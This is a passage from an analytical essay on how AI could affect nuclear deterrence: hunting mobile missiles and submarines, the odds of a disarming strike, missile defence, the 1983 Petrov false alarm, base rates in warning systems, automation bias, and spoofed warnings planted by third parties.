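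The target may move in the meantime. Suppose the sensors lose sight of a launcher that can drive at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction. After 10 minutes it could be anywhere in a circle of about 310 square kilometres, and after 30 minutes, about 2,800. Real launchers have to follow roads and avoid rivers, but the area still grows roughly with the square of the delay, so software that cuts the delay to a third cuts the area to about a ninth. Winter-Levy said that in most unclassified models, the attacker bombards the whole area with nuclear warheads. The smaller area would need about a ninth as many, which could make an attack feasible when it would otherwise need too many warheads.

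### Mobile missiles on land

Russia and China both keep some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks, which image-recognition software is well suited to finding. China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, so anyone can learn their shape and size, and a computer can compare them with every vehicle on the roads in a satellite image. The crews may be easier to find than the trucks. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) described devices that American police use to trick mobile phones into revealing their location, and noted that the same methods could track the technicians who keep a missile force running.

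The attacker has to find every launcher deep inside enemy territory at about the same time, while the enemy is trying to prevent it. Satellites can't see into tunnels. Crews can drive in short bursts when few satellites are overhead, cover stretches of road with netting, or park under bridges. If a state with 20 launchers also builds 80 decoys that the attacker's software can't tell from real ones, the attacker has to hit all 100 vehicles. Faster trucks help too, because doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area the attacker has to search.

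MacDonald argued in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that earlier researchers had badly underestimated the survivability of mobile missiles because they assumed that crews would operate them poorly. In MacDonald's model, simple changes in how crews operate are enough to keep the missiles safe today, and technical countermeasures could keep them safe into the near future. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a proposed American radar system in space could follow China's DF-31 missiles continuously, but concluded that the missiles might not survive a nuclear attack anyway because the United States had so many warheads.

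Li's doubt about tracking is less convincing now than the worry about warheads, because there are far more satellites. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects a large constellation of radar satellites to expose mobile launchers, and reports that the United States plans to launch the first satellite of such a system in 2028. A large enough constellation would leave crews few gaps in coverage in which to move. But it could not detect launchers inside tunnels, so a launcher that stays in its tunnel until it has to fire may be hard to find.

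One countermeasure is itself dangerous. Lalwani noted that in a crisis a state could attack satellites to open gaps in their coverage, and that its rival could easily take the attack as preparation for a first strike.

### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most light, so submarine hunters rely mainly on sound. They can listen for a submarine's noise (passive sonar) or send out pulses and listen for echoes (active sonar). Active sonar gives away its user's position, usually at a much greater range than it can detect a target. Passive sonar is becoming less effective as submarines get quieter and the oceans noisier. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

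Submarines also leave other traces, but these are faint. A steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but only nearby. A moving submarine leaves a wake that sometimes reaches the surface, where radar satellites may pick it up. Pimpale suggests combining these satellites with others whose laser pulses can in principle reach submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) found no evidence that radar satellites could reliably search the open ocean for missile submarines, which usually travel deep and slowly.

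False alarms are a more basic limit, which more data does not remove. A detector covering a large area has to classify sounds as either a submarine or background noise thousands or millions of times an hour. If it made a million classifications an hour and wrongly reported a submarine once in every 100,000, it would produce 240 false alarms a day in a search for perhaps five real submarines. Operators could make the detector less sensitive, but it would then miss the faintest signals, which come from the submarines they most want to find.

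Stefanick also calculated how long it would take to find five missile submarines, each patrolling a separate region of 600,000 square kilometres, if two American attack submarines searched each region. Each searcher moves at 10 kilometres an hour and detects anything within 10 kilometres on either side. A pair would cover its region in about 63 days and would certainly find a missile submarine that stayed still. But a moving submarine can slip into water that has already been searched, so the pair would need about 180 days for a 95% chance of finding it. The chance of finding all five is 77% after 180 days and about 10% after 60.

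These assumptions favour the attacker: the Americans know the boundaries of each patrol region, their sonar never gives a false alarm, and nobody tries to stop them. American missile submarines would be even harder to find, because they patrol an area about ten times as large.

One way to estimate the effect of AI is to give the searchers a longer detection range. If better software doubled the range to 20 kilometres, the chance of finding all five submarines within 60 days would rise from about 10% to about 45%. That would be very valuable to a navy, but a first strike requires locating all five at the same time, and soon. To have a 90% chance of finding them all within a week, the searchers would need a range of about 350 kilometres, and they would still have to track each submarine they found while looking for the others.

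Most specialists expect improvements much smaller than that. *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examined the technologies that might make the seas transparent and concluded that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and only gradually. Stefanick thinks AI may even help the side hiding submarines more than the side searching for them. The AI programs need data about local background noise, and a country can collect far more of that in its own waters, where it can install fixed sensors, than near a rival's coast. Russia and China keep their missile submarines close to home and could use such sensors to find the American submarines that come looking for them.

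Others argue that submarines are becoming easier to find. Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London, attributes this to AI, networked sensors and drones. Asia Times reports Chinese claims that a new detection system could reduce an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5%. It also reports that two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute in London doubt this, because they see no proof that China has built and tested the sensors and networks the system would need. Horowitz (2026), in testimony on China's undersea drones and its "Transparent Oceans" programme, called the conclusions tentative because so little information is public.

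Forecasts that cover decades should also allow for AI that does research. Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos list new ways of identifying undersea vehicles among the problems on which AI agents could try thousands of ideas with little effort, because a correct solution is easy to recognise. For submarines, a correct solution is only partly easy to recognise. A navy can test a new algorithm on recordings, but it will have few recordings of a rival's quietest boats, and no algorithm can recover a sound that never reached the microphone. A breakthrough would more likely come from a new kind of sensor, which the navy would then have to build and install across an ocean.

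The attacker could avoid most of the searching by following each submarine from when it leaves port. The United States did this to every deployed Soviet missile submarine during parts of the Cold War, according to Lieber and Press's brief. Soviet submarines were noisy then and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Even so, Winter-Levy said, the United States never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union. Following today's quieter submarines would occupy much of the American fleet, which had about 50 attack submarines in 2022, down from 96 in 1985.

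Underwater drones could do some of this work. Stefanick's main objection is that they can communicate secretly only over short distances, so a network would need an enormous number of them. A drone that transmitted its position to a receiver 10 kilometres away would probably reveal itself to the submarine it was following. More drones might also make inadvertent escalation more likely, even if none of them could follow a missile submarine for long. A navy hunting attack submarines in a conventional war will sometimes come across missile submarines in the same waters, and the country that owns them may be unable to tell that they were not the target.

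### Bombers in the open

Militaries don't need AI to find bombers, because bombers need long runways and commercial satellites can photograph them on the ground. Bombers are protected by distance, air defences and the chance to take off on warning. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine overcame these protections with small drones that it had smuggled deep into Russia and launched near the bases.

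President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and around 10 of those destroyed. Ukraine's security service said some drones switched to AI guidance when they lost contact with their operators. This may have helped them reach their targets, but people had chosen the bases and planned the routes, and aircraft parked in the open are not hard to recognise.

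Russia had long maintained that even a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response. When Ukrainian drones destroyed some of its bombers, it launched large missile and drone attacks on Ukrainian cities but did not use nuclear weapons. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* presents the Ukrainian operation as a spectacular example of a wider failure of nuclear deterrence. The operation showed that Russia's threat had failed to deter Ukraine. It is weaker evidence about what a nuclear power would do if it feared losing its ability to retaliate, because Russia still had its silos, mobile missiles and submarines, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons with which to follow up the attack. If American drones had destroyed the same bombers during a crisis with the United States, Russian leaders would have had to consider what further attack might follow.

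Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that AI-targeted autonomous weapons could hit nuclear infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation. It cites India's 2025 war with Pakistan as a case of such an attack.

### The odds of a perfect strike

Suppose a state has N launchers, and an attacker has a probability p of destroying each one, independently of the others. The probability that the attacker destroys all of them is p^N.

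| Chance of destroying each launcher (p) | Chance that none of 20 survives | Chance that none of 100 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% |

An attacker that can destroy nine launchers out of ten would therefore probably fail to destroy all 20. To have a 90% chance of complete success, it would need p to be about 0.995 against 20 launchers and 0.999 against 100. These are very high probabilities for anything in war, especially since p covers three steps: finding the launcher, tracking it until the weapon arrives, and destroying it. If each step works 95% of the time, p is only about 0.86, and the chance of destroying all 20 is about 5%.

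By the same formula, a defender that wants to keep the chance of a perfect strike below 10% needs about 230 launchers if p is 0.99, but only 22 if netting, tunnels and decoys bring p down to 0.9. In this example, better hiding saves the defender more than 200 launchers, and probably costs much less than they would.

The case for fusing data from different sensors depends partly on the sensors failing independently. That assumption is wrong, and the error can favour either side. Suppose that optical, radar and radio sensors each miss one launcher in ten. If their failures are unrelated, only one launcher in a thousand will escape all three. But a tunnel may hide a silent launcher from all of them at once, and if every miss happens this way, the combined system still misses one in ten. A good decoy could also fool every sensor.

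However, a single breach could expose the whole force. If hackers read the orders that tell each crew where to park, the attacker no longer has to find each of the 20 launchers separately. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the hackers get every location right, and a 10% chance that the whole list is false because the defender planted it. On average the attacker still destroys 18 of the 20 launchers, as in the independent case with p at 0.9. But its chance of destroying all of them is now 90% instead of 12%. In the remaining 10% of cases, it destroys none and could face retaliation from all 20.

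No government could know in advance which of these situations it was in. It can test a missile, but it can't rehearse a simultaneous attack on all of a rival's launchers and submarines. It also can't try out a cyberattack on the real command network without risking that the rival would notice and mistake it for the start of a war. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might well doubt the system, and even a president who believed it might refuse to start a nuclear war on that basis.

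This is a strong argument that a perfect strike is unlikely, but p^N matters most to a government that would find even one surviving missile unacceptable. Winter-Levy described that view as dominant among academics. US policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. A government could decide to strike first without expecting to destroy every launcher. With 20 launchers and p at 0.9, two survive on average. The attacker would probably still suffer a nuclear strike, but its expected losses would be much lower. The sceptics are probably right that AI won't soon make a first strike safe, but this doesn't settle whether it could make one more tempting in a crisis.

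### Whether deception can keep up

In 2018 Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation and Andrew Lohn warned that AI could undermine nuclear stability by 2040. In a 2023 book, Geist instead emphasised how much AI could aid deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his later view that AI may act as a "fog of war machine", making it harder to be sure where an enemy's forces are and so allowing deterrence to hold.

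The hider has some advantages. It controls what the sensors detect, including during peacetime exercises and missile tests, which provide the data an enemy uses to train its software. Winter-Levy suggested that states might alter their tests to spoil those data. The hider could also use AI to generate false radio traffic or the sound of a submarine that isn't there. Stefanick expects only a modest gain at sea, because a navy can already play a recording of a submarine through an underwater speaker.

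But the defender can't fully test its deception either. A missile force can check its decoys only against its best guess at American software, and the real software may be better. Deception might still protect the force, because an attacker unsure of success would probably hold back. But it might not reassure the government that owns the force, which could still prepare for the worst.

Pimpale counters the sceptics by arguing that each task in a disarming strike may be physically possible but has always been too expensive. If AI cut the cost of military hardware to a tenth by the mid-2030s, the leading country could build satellites, drones and missiles faster than its rival could build decoys and launchers. For example, a defender who needs a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile loses the spending race, but would win it if the interceptor's price fell to $100,000 while the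 rival's missile still cost $1 million.

Pimpale's figures don't quite support a tenfold cut in costs. At two American rocket companies, research and development accounted for 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales for another 21% or 22%. If AI made all of this free, the companies would still have to pay for production, which took the remaining 31% to 51%. To reduce total costs to a tenth, they would also have to cut production costs by roughly 70% to 80%, and Pimpale says that the forecast does not rely on better robots. Some production costs would certainly fall, since the price of components such as star trackers, which satellites use to find their orientation, consists largely of engineering and testing. But a country that built tens of thousands of interceptors would already be spreading its research costs over many units, so free research would save less on each one.

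A smaller saving could still matter if only one side had it. However, the defender's best measures, such as digging tunnels and putting up nets, are cheap and mostly low-tech, so a rival with inferior AI can still use them.

### Golden Dome and the missiles that survive

Missile defence works much better after a first strike than before one, which is why Kent and Thaler found that it generally eroded stability. Suppose a country has 100 interceptors, each with a 70% chance of stopping a warhead, and normally fires two at each target. If a rival launches 300 warheads, the defence can engage only 50 and will stop about 45, so about 255 get through. If a first strike has left the rival with 15 warheads, the defence can fire six interceptors at each, and the chance that any warhead gets through is about 1%, assuming the interceptors fail independently.

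In January 2025 President Donald Trump announced a large expansion of American air and missile defence called "Golden Dome" (Perry World House, 2026). The plans include orbiting interceptors that would hit missiles soon after launch. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) estimate that this would take from several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, at an initial cost of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. So many are needed because an interceptor has very little time to reach a missile while the missile's engines are still burning, and most interceptors will be over the wrong part of the world at any given moment. The satellites also fall out of orbit and need replacing.

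Stein and colleagues consider such interceptors a poor choice, partly because Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures. Winter-Levy cited a possible cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a defence that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but certainly not Russia's. AI could help predict a missile's path or separate warheads from decoys in space, but only if its training data resembled the decoys an enemy used. If one type of decoy fooled all six interceptors in the example above, firing six would be no better than firing one.

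Russian and Chinese planners have more reason to worry that the missile defence system might stop whatever remained after an American attack than that it might stop their full arsenal. They have to consider how well it might work in the 2040s, because new missiles and submarines take many years to build, and they can't assume that it will fail. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles underwater, where no missile defence could intercept it.

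### Reacting to a capability that does not yet work

A government whose missiles might be vulnerable to a tracking system has little reason to wait for proof that the system works, because even a small chance that it does can justify an expensive response. Preparing for a system that turns out not to work wastes money, but ignoring one that works may leave the government unable to retaliate, and it might not find out until a crisis.

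Software makes this worse because it is harder to observe than hardware. A country that found a much better way to read its existing satellite images could keep the discovery secret, as Winter-Levy pointed out. It could not hide sensors scattered across an ocean or thousands of interceptors in orbit. Rivals could not respond quickly even if they suspected such a discovery. Generous and colleagues note that the United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If AI research moves much faster than that, a nuclear force could be exposed for years before its owner can adapt it.

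The available responses carry different risks. Building more warheads adds to the arms race, and the rival may build more too or look for better ways to find them. China is expanding its nuclear forces, but it is unclear how much this has to do with fear of American counterforce. Sending launchers out of their garrisons protects them, but in a crisis it can look like preparation for an attack. Driving them faster makes accidents more likely, and radio silence makes it harder to cancel an order. A government that fears for its command posts may let junior officers decide when to launch, which increases the chance of a launch that no leader ordered.

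A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, predicts that states will accept high-risk strategies like these to preserve their ability to threaten a nuclear strike. Deeper tunnels and better decoys would be safer, since they make a rival's attack less likely to succeed without threatening the rival or shortening anyone's time to decide. But a government that can't be sure its decoys work may want something it can rely on sooner.

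Launch on warning is the fastest remedy. A state that plans to fire its missiles when its sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead lands, no longer needs those missiles to survive a strike, so its rival's ability to find them matters much less. A state with a working warning system can adopt the policy without building new missiles. Pimpale expects threatened states to rely on it more heavily. They would have only minutes to decide whether a warning was real, because a land-based missile takes less than half an hour to travel between the United States and Russia or China, and one from a nearby submarine could arrive in about ten minutes.

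## False warnings in 1983, and AI in nuclear warning today

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack. The officer on duty judged it a false alarm, for reasons that had little to do with how reliable the system rated the report. Modern software could strengthen some of those reasons and hide others.

### The alarm at Serpukhov-15

Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces, was working the overnight shift at Serpukhov-15, a station outside Moscow that monitored the Oko early-warning satellites. A siren sounded, and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". The satellites had reported an American missile, and then they reported four more. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the man who saved the world, dies at 77* (2017) quotes him telling the BBC in 2013, "I just sat there for a few seconds."

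Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board, and hardliners in the Kremlin increasingly believed that an American attack was coming, according to WGBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017). The alert had the system's highest confidence level, and protocol required Petrov to report it to his superiors immediately, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*. Instead, he called army headquarters and reported a malfunction.

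His main reason, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that five missiles were too few, because he expected a real American attack to begin with enough missiles to cripple the Soviet Union. He also didn't fully trust the satellite system, which was new. A biographical article, *Stanislav Petrov*, adds that the alert had passed through 30 layers of verification suspiciously quickly, and that ground radar still showed nothing some minutes later. But Petrov said in 2013 that he had never been sure the alert was false.

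The cause turned out to be sunlight on high clouds above North Dakota, in a rare alignment with the satellites' orbits. The Soviet military later dealt with the problem without AI, by cross-checking against a geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator and so views the same clouds from a different angle.

The US National Park Service (2020) says Petrov's decision is credited with preventing a mistaken nuclear attack, and the Irregular Warfare Center considers that retaliation would have been almost certain if he had reported the launch. The Center's claim is probably too strong, because Petrov could only pass on a warning. His superiors would have had to believe it, Soviet leaders would have had to order a launch, and all of them could have asked what the radar showed. But they would have had less time than he did, and they would have started from an alert that the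 responsible officer had endorsed.

### AI in warning and command in 2026

The American defence analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department is focusing on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. They say some nuclear work continues, for example on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems.

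Some official statements sound more ambitious. In March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the mission of US Strategic Command, where they help analyse large streams of data. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the remark as a sign of danger. But the data could be anything from maintenance records to radar tracks, so the commander and the two analysts may both be right.

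The American warning system already uses semi-automated equipment to detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the results, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks by judging from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it was a missile. It is unclear whether operators use that software yet.

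In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited companies to propose a system that would combine radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The invitation, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), says the software must display its results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two, but sets no numerical limit on false alarms. The software should also attach a confidence score to each alert and be able to send its output directly to other machines.

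*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the project as help for missile defence crews, who have to decide quickly where to use scarce interceptors. The invitation does not mention nuclear weapons, though Agahi discusses it as a possible aid to nuclear warning. The US Space Force's Space Systems Command also wants to integrate AI with missile tracking and orbiting interceptors, and plans to demonstrate an interceptor system by 2028.

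Other uses are still mostly proposals. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for odd readings that indicate a broken sensor. Some advocates also want AI to help commanders, including the president, make nuclear decisions.

Less is public about other countries. China and Russia are experimenting with decision support systems in their command structures, mainly for conventional war as far as outsiders can tell.

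The "back seat" is only partly reassuring, because AI can affect a nuclear warning even when it isn't part of the warning system. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) points to intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, all of which can shape how leaders interpret a warning. If the output of an ordinary intelligence program suggests that a rival is preparing for war, an officer who sees a missile alert an hour later will be more inclined to believe it.

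### How likely an alarm is to be real

A very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. People who overlook this commit the base-rate fallacy, which is judging evidence without considering how common the event is. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) gives an example from the search for extraterrestrial life. If 10 signals in a million are artificial, and an algorithm recognises 99.9% of them, a signal it labels artificial may still have only a 1% chance of being artificial.

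The same arithmetic applies to missiles. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 of the other days. Over a million days, the system would detect 99 of 100 real attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9% of its roughly 1,100 alarms would be real.

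If AI cuts the false alarms tenfold, to about 100 in a million days, and there are 99 real alarms, the chance that any one alarm is real rises to about 50%. This is a large improvement, but an officer who trusted every alarm would still be wrong about half the time.

The daily chance of attack is the least certain of these numbers, and it matters as much as the quality of the system. The table keeps the detection rate at 99% and varies the other two numbers. All three are illustrative.

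| Chance of a real attack that day | Alarm is real, with 1 false alarm per 1,000 days | Alarm is real, with 1 false alarm per 10,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99% |

A Soviet hardliner in 1983 might have put the chance of an American attack at 1 in 100. By that estimate, an alarm from the less accurate system would have been 91% likely to be real. He would have been wrong about American intentions, and that mistake would have made him too confident in the alarm. The example puts numbers on Schelling's point that frightened governments demand less evidence.

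The same calculation shows how Petrov's two reasons could outweigh both the hardliner's fear of an attack and the satellite warning. The hardliner's 91% is odds of 10 to 1 in favour of an attack. If one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, but half of all false alarms would look like that, the small number divides the odds by 50, and the probability falls to about 17%. If radar would have detected a real attack by then nine times out of ten, the lack of a radar detection divides the odds by another 10, and the probability falls to about 2%.

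Even one false alarm in 1,000 days is a demanding standard. If the sensors pick up 1,000 events a day that could be mistaken for a launch, such as forest fires or sunlit clouds, the software can misjudge no more than one in a million. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that machine-learning programs for detecting computer break-ins mostly had false alarm rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000. Today's programs may be much better. But Scharre and Depp say cybersecurity is the use of AI that is advancing in nuclear command, and a false report that hackers have entered the command network would be frightening in itself.

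People also treat false alarms differently when they are rarer. At one false alarm per 1,000 days, a crew would see one about every three years and would learn to look for the fault. At one per 10,000 days, or about every 27 years, an officer could serve a whole career without seeing one. Suppose officers pass on 5% of the old system's false alarms as real, but 80% of the new system's, because they trust it. Over a million days, leaders would receive 50 false reports of an attack under the old system and 80 under the new one.

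Leaders who made no such error could still be in more danger from the alarms they received. In the first-strike model described earlier, a government whose threshold had fallen to 0.3 would wait after an alarm that was 9% likely to be real, but attack after one that was 50% likely to be real. It would be following the model correctly in attacking, even though half of such alarms would be false.

### How people treat a machine's advice

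Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how much 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, trust software. Participants had to identify pictured aircraft as belonging to their own military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds, then ten harder ones with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most of the harder rounds, an adviser gave an opinion after the participants' first answer, which they could then keep or change. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

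Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. With an AI adviser, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% in the middle of the range, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. These figures don't show how much of the reliance on advice was a mistake, because some of the advice was correct.

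*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) comes closer to measuring the mistakes. It compares how 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey performed on the same task. In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the answer for themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the survey group in 9.0%. Those are shares of all trials, including the ones in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, and after adjusting for differences between the groups, the estimates were about 8% and 18%.

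Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. These figures probably exaggerate their distrust. They describe the comparison as limited to advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but it seems to include almost all the advice cadets received in the easier rounds. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four rounds out of nine, which gives about 520 rounds with advice, and the comparison includes 516. Random advice should have contradicted the cadets in only about half of those, so many of the "rejections" may be cases in which the cadet and the AI already agreed.

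The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Kahn and colleagues consider the cadets' response well calibrated, as it would be in a unit where the label reflected real tests. In the experiment, the advice was wrong just as often under either label, so the cadets gained nothing from their extra trust. A much better warning system would have impressive test results, and officers trained to respect such results might be the most inclined to believe its rare false alarm. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

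The experiment does not establish that military training solves the problem. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets were volunteers who had higher practice scores and knew more about AI, although adjusting for both did not remove the difference. The experiment also could not test errors of omission, in which people do nothing because the software gave no alert. Nor could an aircraft quiz taken for a little course credit recreate the pressure Petrov felt.

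Crews in real operations have trusted automated systems both too much and too little. In 2003, failures in the tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and Horowitz and Kahn partly blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. The Vincennes case counts against citing Petrov as proof that humans should overrule machines.

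*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that automation bias may decline as people gain experience with AI. This seems likely for office software, but nuclear warning crews get very little of the experience that would help, since none has ever seen a real attack on its country.

### Warnings planted by a third party

Sunlight caused the false warnings of 1983, but a person might also create one deliberately. Cold War strategists worried about "catalytic" nuclear war, in which a third party provokes two nuclear powers into fighting each other. They mainly feared that a small or new nuclear power would provoke a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, argues that the danger has become more plausible because the third party no longer needs a nuclear weapon.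 It could use AI-assisted cyberattacks on early-warning satellites and radars, or feed false information to leaders who are already overloaded and relying on quick intuition.

His opening example is from 2016, when a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was fictitious. A fabricated video of an Israeli leader making the threat might have been more convincing, and anyone can now produce one cheaply. Still, the story led only to a tweet, and the official denial settled the matter. Asif had no radar track or satellite alert that seemed to confirm the threat.

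A planted missile warning would have to pass the checks that the 1983 alarm failed. The attacker would need to simulate a large barrage, because an officer might dismiss five missiles. The false missiles would have to appear on satellites first and on ground radar minutes later, along believable paths. Any other satellite with a view of the launch sites would have to show them too. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of falsifying the satellite data undetected, and the same chance with the radar data. If the two systems are separate, the chance of falsifying both is 1%.

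Software that combines the two could weaken this protection. If officers see only the combined picture, an attacker who breaks into that one program may not need to touch the satellites or the radar, and the chance could be 10% again. Combining data can also create false agreement. A fake video might appear in a news report, an intelligence summary might repeat the report, and the software might then count all three as separate evidence. The Defense Innovation Unit wants its system to record where data came from, which should help catch such errors if somebody checks the record.

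It would be easier to leave the sensors alone and make leaders more afraid of an attack. In the table above, raising the estimated chance of attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 makes an alarm as believable as cutting false alarms tenfold would. A convincing forgery could raise leaders' estimate that much during a crisis. But the attacker would still have to wait for a false alarm to occur on its own. If false alarms occur on 1 in 1,000 days, the chance of one during a ten-day crisis is about 1%.

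Few third parties have both the means and the motive to provoke a nuclear war by deceiving a great power's sensors. A state capable of doing so would risk discovery and have to live with the effects of the war. A terrorist group might accept those risks, but Johnson concedes that an attack on warning systems is probably beyond less sophisticated groups, though he expects AI to lower the barrier. That concession is weaker now than in 2021. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites evidence published by the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 that both states and non-state groups were trying to use advanced AI for cyber, influence and military-related activities. A third party could probably make an existing crisis worse, but would find it much harder to start a nuclear war between two calm governments.

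### Better warnings and more time

The case for using AI in nuclear warning is that it would make warnings more accurate and get them to leaders sooner. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) argues that better software can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Fewer false alarms make a mistaken launch less likely. A rival also has less reason to try a surprise attack, because it is less likely to succeed when fewer attacks are missed.

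Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) adds that faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate. If a missile from a nearby submarine will land in ten minutes and officers need eight to confirm the launch, the president has two minutes to decide. If software helps them confirm it in three, the president has seven, which might be enough to call the other side. This benefit comes from shortening the time people spend checking. Cutting the delay before data reach a screen from five seconds to two may matter a great deal to an interceptor crew, but it would give the president only three more seconds.

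Whether leaders get those five minutes depends on how their government uses them. A state that can absorb an attack and still retaliate can spend all the extra time on checking, but one that fears for its missiles may use the same software to prepare an earlier launch. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* likewise concludes that AI's effect depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities. The Arms Control Association warns that the speed AI makes possible may endanger human oversight, including of the plans behind a decision.

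Warning software is hard to make accurate because nobody has data from a real nuclear attack. Developers can train it on missile tests, satellite launches and simulations, but they cannot easily simulate a cause of error that they haven't thought of. Few people before 1983 would have thought of that particular alignment of clouds, sun and orbits. The Defense Innovation Unit favours proposals that use synthetic data. Such data would help with missiles that a rival has not yet tested, but a simulation reflects its designers' assumptions about how the missiles would behave.

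Agahi distinguishes between detecting a launch, which AI may do very well, and deciding whether it is a threat, which requires an understanding of politics. Petrov's best argument was political, because it concerned what the United States would want to achieve. Programmers could turn his argument into a rule that treats any attack of fewer than 20 missiles as doubtful, but a rival that learned of the rule could exploit it by launching 19 missiles first.

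Peters (2026) suggests in *AI in the nuclear fight?* that AI could also be useful politically, by helping officials "understand escalation pathways", but insists that responsible states cannot hand the decision on nuclear use to a computer. Software that reminded a president how a rival had interpreted earlier exercises might prevent a bad misreading. It could also give a wrong account of the rival's fears with no sign of uncertainty, and a president would have trouble checking it in seven minutes.

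Cautious uses appear to be more common so far. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) predicted that most nuclear powers would probably avoid further automation of warning and command, except where people and machines worked together to reduce false alarms, or where a state feared for its ability to retaliate. Northrop Grumman's software for rejecting false tracks fits the first exception. It may be the best use of AI in this field, because it is meant to give officers fewer reasons to act. But it might reject a real missile, so officers should be able to see what it has removed.

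### What the human is shown

Pledges to keep humans in control mostly do not specify how software selects and presents the information a person uses to decide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that anyone can define meaningful control when leaders rely on AI assessments, or when events move too fast for them to do otherwise.

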